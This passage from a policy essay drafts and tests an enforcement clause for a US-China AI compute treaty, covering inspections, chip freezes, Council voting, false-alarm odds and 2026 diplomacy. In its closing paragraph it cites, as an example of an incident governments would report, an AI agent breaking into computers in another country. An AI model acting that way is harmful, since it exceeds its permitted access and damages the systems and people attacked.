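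1. A party is in breach if a training run at a declared site exceeds the ceiling by more than 5 per cent, if its territory contains an undeclared cluster of more than 1,000 AI chips, if it transfers AI chips without approval, or if it keeps inspectors out of a site for more than 24 hours. A party that halts an excessive run and reports it before the inspectors do is not in breach.
2. Inspectors shall send a first report to all parties. Within 72 hours, a second team shall confirm or reject it, using a different kind of evidence. If the party obstructs the second team, the first report stands.
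3. On confirmation, the party shall switch off the chips concerned, and inspectors shall seal them along with any model trained on them. The party then has 14 days to show a panel of experts that the finding is wrong. If the panel agrees, inspectors remove the seals and a common fund pays compensation. If it does not agree within the 14 days, the finding is final.
4. Once the finding is final, all parties shall stop transferring AI chips and chip-making equipment to the party in breach, unless the Council votes against this by a double majority of at least four members in each group.
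5. After 90 days, inspectors shall report whether the party has corrected the breach. If it has, the suspension ends and inspectors remove the seals from lawful chips. If not, the suspension continues for another 90 days, unless the Council ends it by the same double majority.
6. No amendment and no notice of withdrawal affects an open case.

The freeze would begin three days after the first report, the suspension after 17 days, and the first review after 107 days. By contrast, WTO members can take 31 months to reach retaliation. A freeze on the third day could interrupt the five-week training run in the earlier example, and a suspension after 17 days would fall well within the months that Gan's model allows at the start of a pause.

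Confirming a finding in 72 hours is demanding but feasible at declared sites. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, every large cluster could have to be reachable within 12 hours from an international airport, which would leave inspectors about two days for the work. That may be too short to settle a dispute about how to count several rounds of training, so the treaty would need to set the counting rule beforehand.

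Governments vote only under paragraph 4 and in the paragraph 5 review. Even then, letting the accused state vote would make little difference, because it would be short of votes in the other two groups. The panel has more influence than the Council over a doubtful case, so the parties should agree on a list of experts when they sign and draw the panel's members from it by lot, leaving out citizens of the accused state and of any state that supplied the evidence.

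### Testing the clause

Suppose an American company in Texas trains a model with 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 40 per cent above the ceiling. Instruments at the site record the excess, and the second team confirms it from the power records. The company says it did two separate runs, but the treaty's counting rule treats them as one. To prevent the suspension, the United States would need four votes from Beijing's group, which it would be unlikely to get.

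The legal result is clear, but other governments would have to carry it out. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and its status makes it hard to join a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites through an arrangement that includes the United States. The clause would then require Taiwan to cut off the United States, and it would probably find reasons not to because it relies on the United States for its defence.

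The freeze would therefore matter more than the suspension. American officials would have to enforce it against an American company, and they would need a law that allowed this. Congress passed a similar law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms. But no one could force a president to act. Under the clause, the other parties would know within days that the United States was refusing, but they could do little more than release China from its own limits.

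**An undeclared Chinese cluster.** Suppose American intelligence reports 5,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse in China. Inspectors can ask to enter without a Council vote, and a refusal becomes a breach after 24 hours. If they get in, one team counts the chips and the other compares their serial numbers with the register and the factory records. The finding would stand even if Beijing said the owner had hidden the cluster from the government too, because China's obligation covers everything on its territory.

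The suspension would then take effect unless China won four votes from Washington's group, but China would lose little from it. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced one China may buy, and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them while China tries to build its own supply. A few days earlier, the US Commerce Department had also tightened the rules on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

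For a suspension to hurt China, the agreement would first have to give it something to lose, such as the right to buy better chips for monitored sites. The Montreal Protocol's fund gained influence over developing countries in this way. The United States would probably resist, because the chips would strengthen its main competitor. Without such a right, China's main loss would be the 5,000 sealed chips, worth about $155 million at the 2025 price of an H100.

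Suppose that inspectors find 2,000 undeclared chips in an American ally and 2,000 in a close partner of China. Both countries import all their AI chips, so a suspension would hurt them badly. If imposing a penalty required a double majority, either state could escape with the support of a few friends in its own group. Under the clause, each would need four votes in every group, or 12 in all, to escape.

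The two blocs might agree to spare both states, much as Poland and Hungary promised to protect each other, but they would still need the votes of four of the seven unaligned members each time. Those members could be open to offers of trade or chips in exchange for their votes, so the arrangement reduces shielding without ruling it out. With only two groups, a deal between Washington and Beijing would be enough to protect both states.

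A supplier could also keep selling to its ally in secret. Under paragraph 1 those sales would be unapproved transfers, so the supplier would be in breach. Inspectors could find them by comparing the factory records with the buyer's register. Enforcement would work well against a supplier that depends on others for its chips or machines, but against the United States it would face the same difficulty as in the Texas case.

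A faulty sensor could make a lawful data centre in India appear to be hiding a training run. In the earlier example, with 200 inspections a year and two independent tests, false alarms lead to a wrongful freeze about once in 12 years. If the panel then accepts nine in ten correct explanations, a wrongful suspension happens about once in 125 years.

Those odds depend on the second team being independent of the first. If the two teams shared half of their false alarms, there would be about one wrongful suspension every five years. If an idle chip loses $2 an hour in rent, a wrongful 14-day freeze of 10,000 chips would cost about $6.7 million, which a common fund could repay.

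The safeguards also help offenders escape suspension. If each test has a 95 per cent detection rate and an offender has a one-in-five chance of persuading the panel, 72 per cent of the breaches at inspected sites would lead to a suspension (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8). If that penalty is worth 15, the expected loss is 10.8, which is barely enough to deter a breach worth 10 and too little to deter one worth 12. Deterrence would be weaker still because inspectors would visit only some of the sites. Strengthening the penalty would be better than dropping the second test, because dropping it would multiply the false alarms by 50.

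The suspension would be harshest on countries that import their chips. To impose a significant penalty on the two leading powers, drafters would have to add a large deposit or a limited right for each power to match the other's breach.

### Would Washington and Beijing bind themselves?

The best argument for the United States and China to bind themselves is that each would also bind the other. The United States would gain access to Chinese data centres and a freeze that Beijing could not veto. China would gain a limit on the country that leads in AI, and a penalty procedure that an American administration could not start based only on its own suspicion. Neither could punish the other without evidence that two teams had checked, which is safer for both than leaving the decision to a council of the two countries.

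A government would also find it hard to slow down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without limiting anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. So each power has a reason to want a rule that covers the other's allies, and neither is likely to accept one that exempts them.

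But these benefits matter only to a government that fears an uncontrolled race more than it wants to win. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead. Bessent calls that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Nobody could compel either country to keep its word. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes an argument from *Freeing Thucydides* that this can prevent a deal. A rising state cannot bind its future self, so a declining state cannot trust its promises and may prefer to fight while it still can. The post predicts that AI systems will become useful for enforcing agreements and that lie detection will make those agreements more stable, but concedes that AI would still be weak at enforcement when the deal had to start.

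Leaders may also agree to an enforcement clause and then not carry it out. Freezing a large American laboratory would anger its investors, its customers and the armed forces that use its models. The Chinese government might be protecting its own secret programme. The United States has blocked WTO appointments for years over much smaller interests. A president could likewise stop paying for the inspectors or dispute the finding without formally leaving the treaty.

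Personal trust between leaders is a poor substitute for an enforcement clause. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as "you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and an AI agreement would have to outlast it.

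The United States and China are still far from agreeing on a limit that a penalty could enforce. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After the summit in Washington later that month, they added a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House promised the dialogue's next exchange "by November" and China's State Council promised it "in November", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

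Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The new American chip restrictions followed on 16 November, and two Chinese ministries objected. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that three days later in Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control.

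The understanding on military AI that Bessent described afterwards could not trigger a penalty in its present form because, as TechRadar notes, the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. As of late November, their next opportunity to settle this is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the two presidents are also due to deal with tariffs and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

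The incident channel is the most promising place to start, because a duty to report can be written so that breaches are countable. The governments could agree to notify each other within 24 hours of listed kinds of incident, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, and to answer questions within five days. They could publish every missed deadline, with no further penalty at first. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. A few years of kept or missed deadlines would give each government some evidence, which it now lacks, of how the other behaves when a rule is inconvenient.
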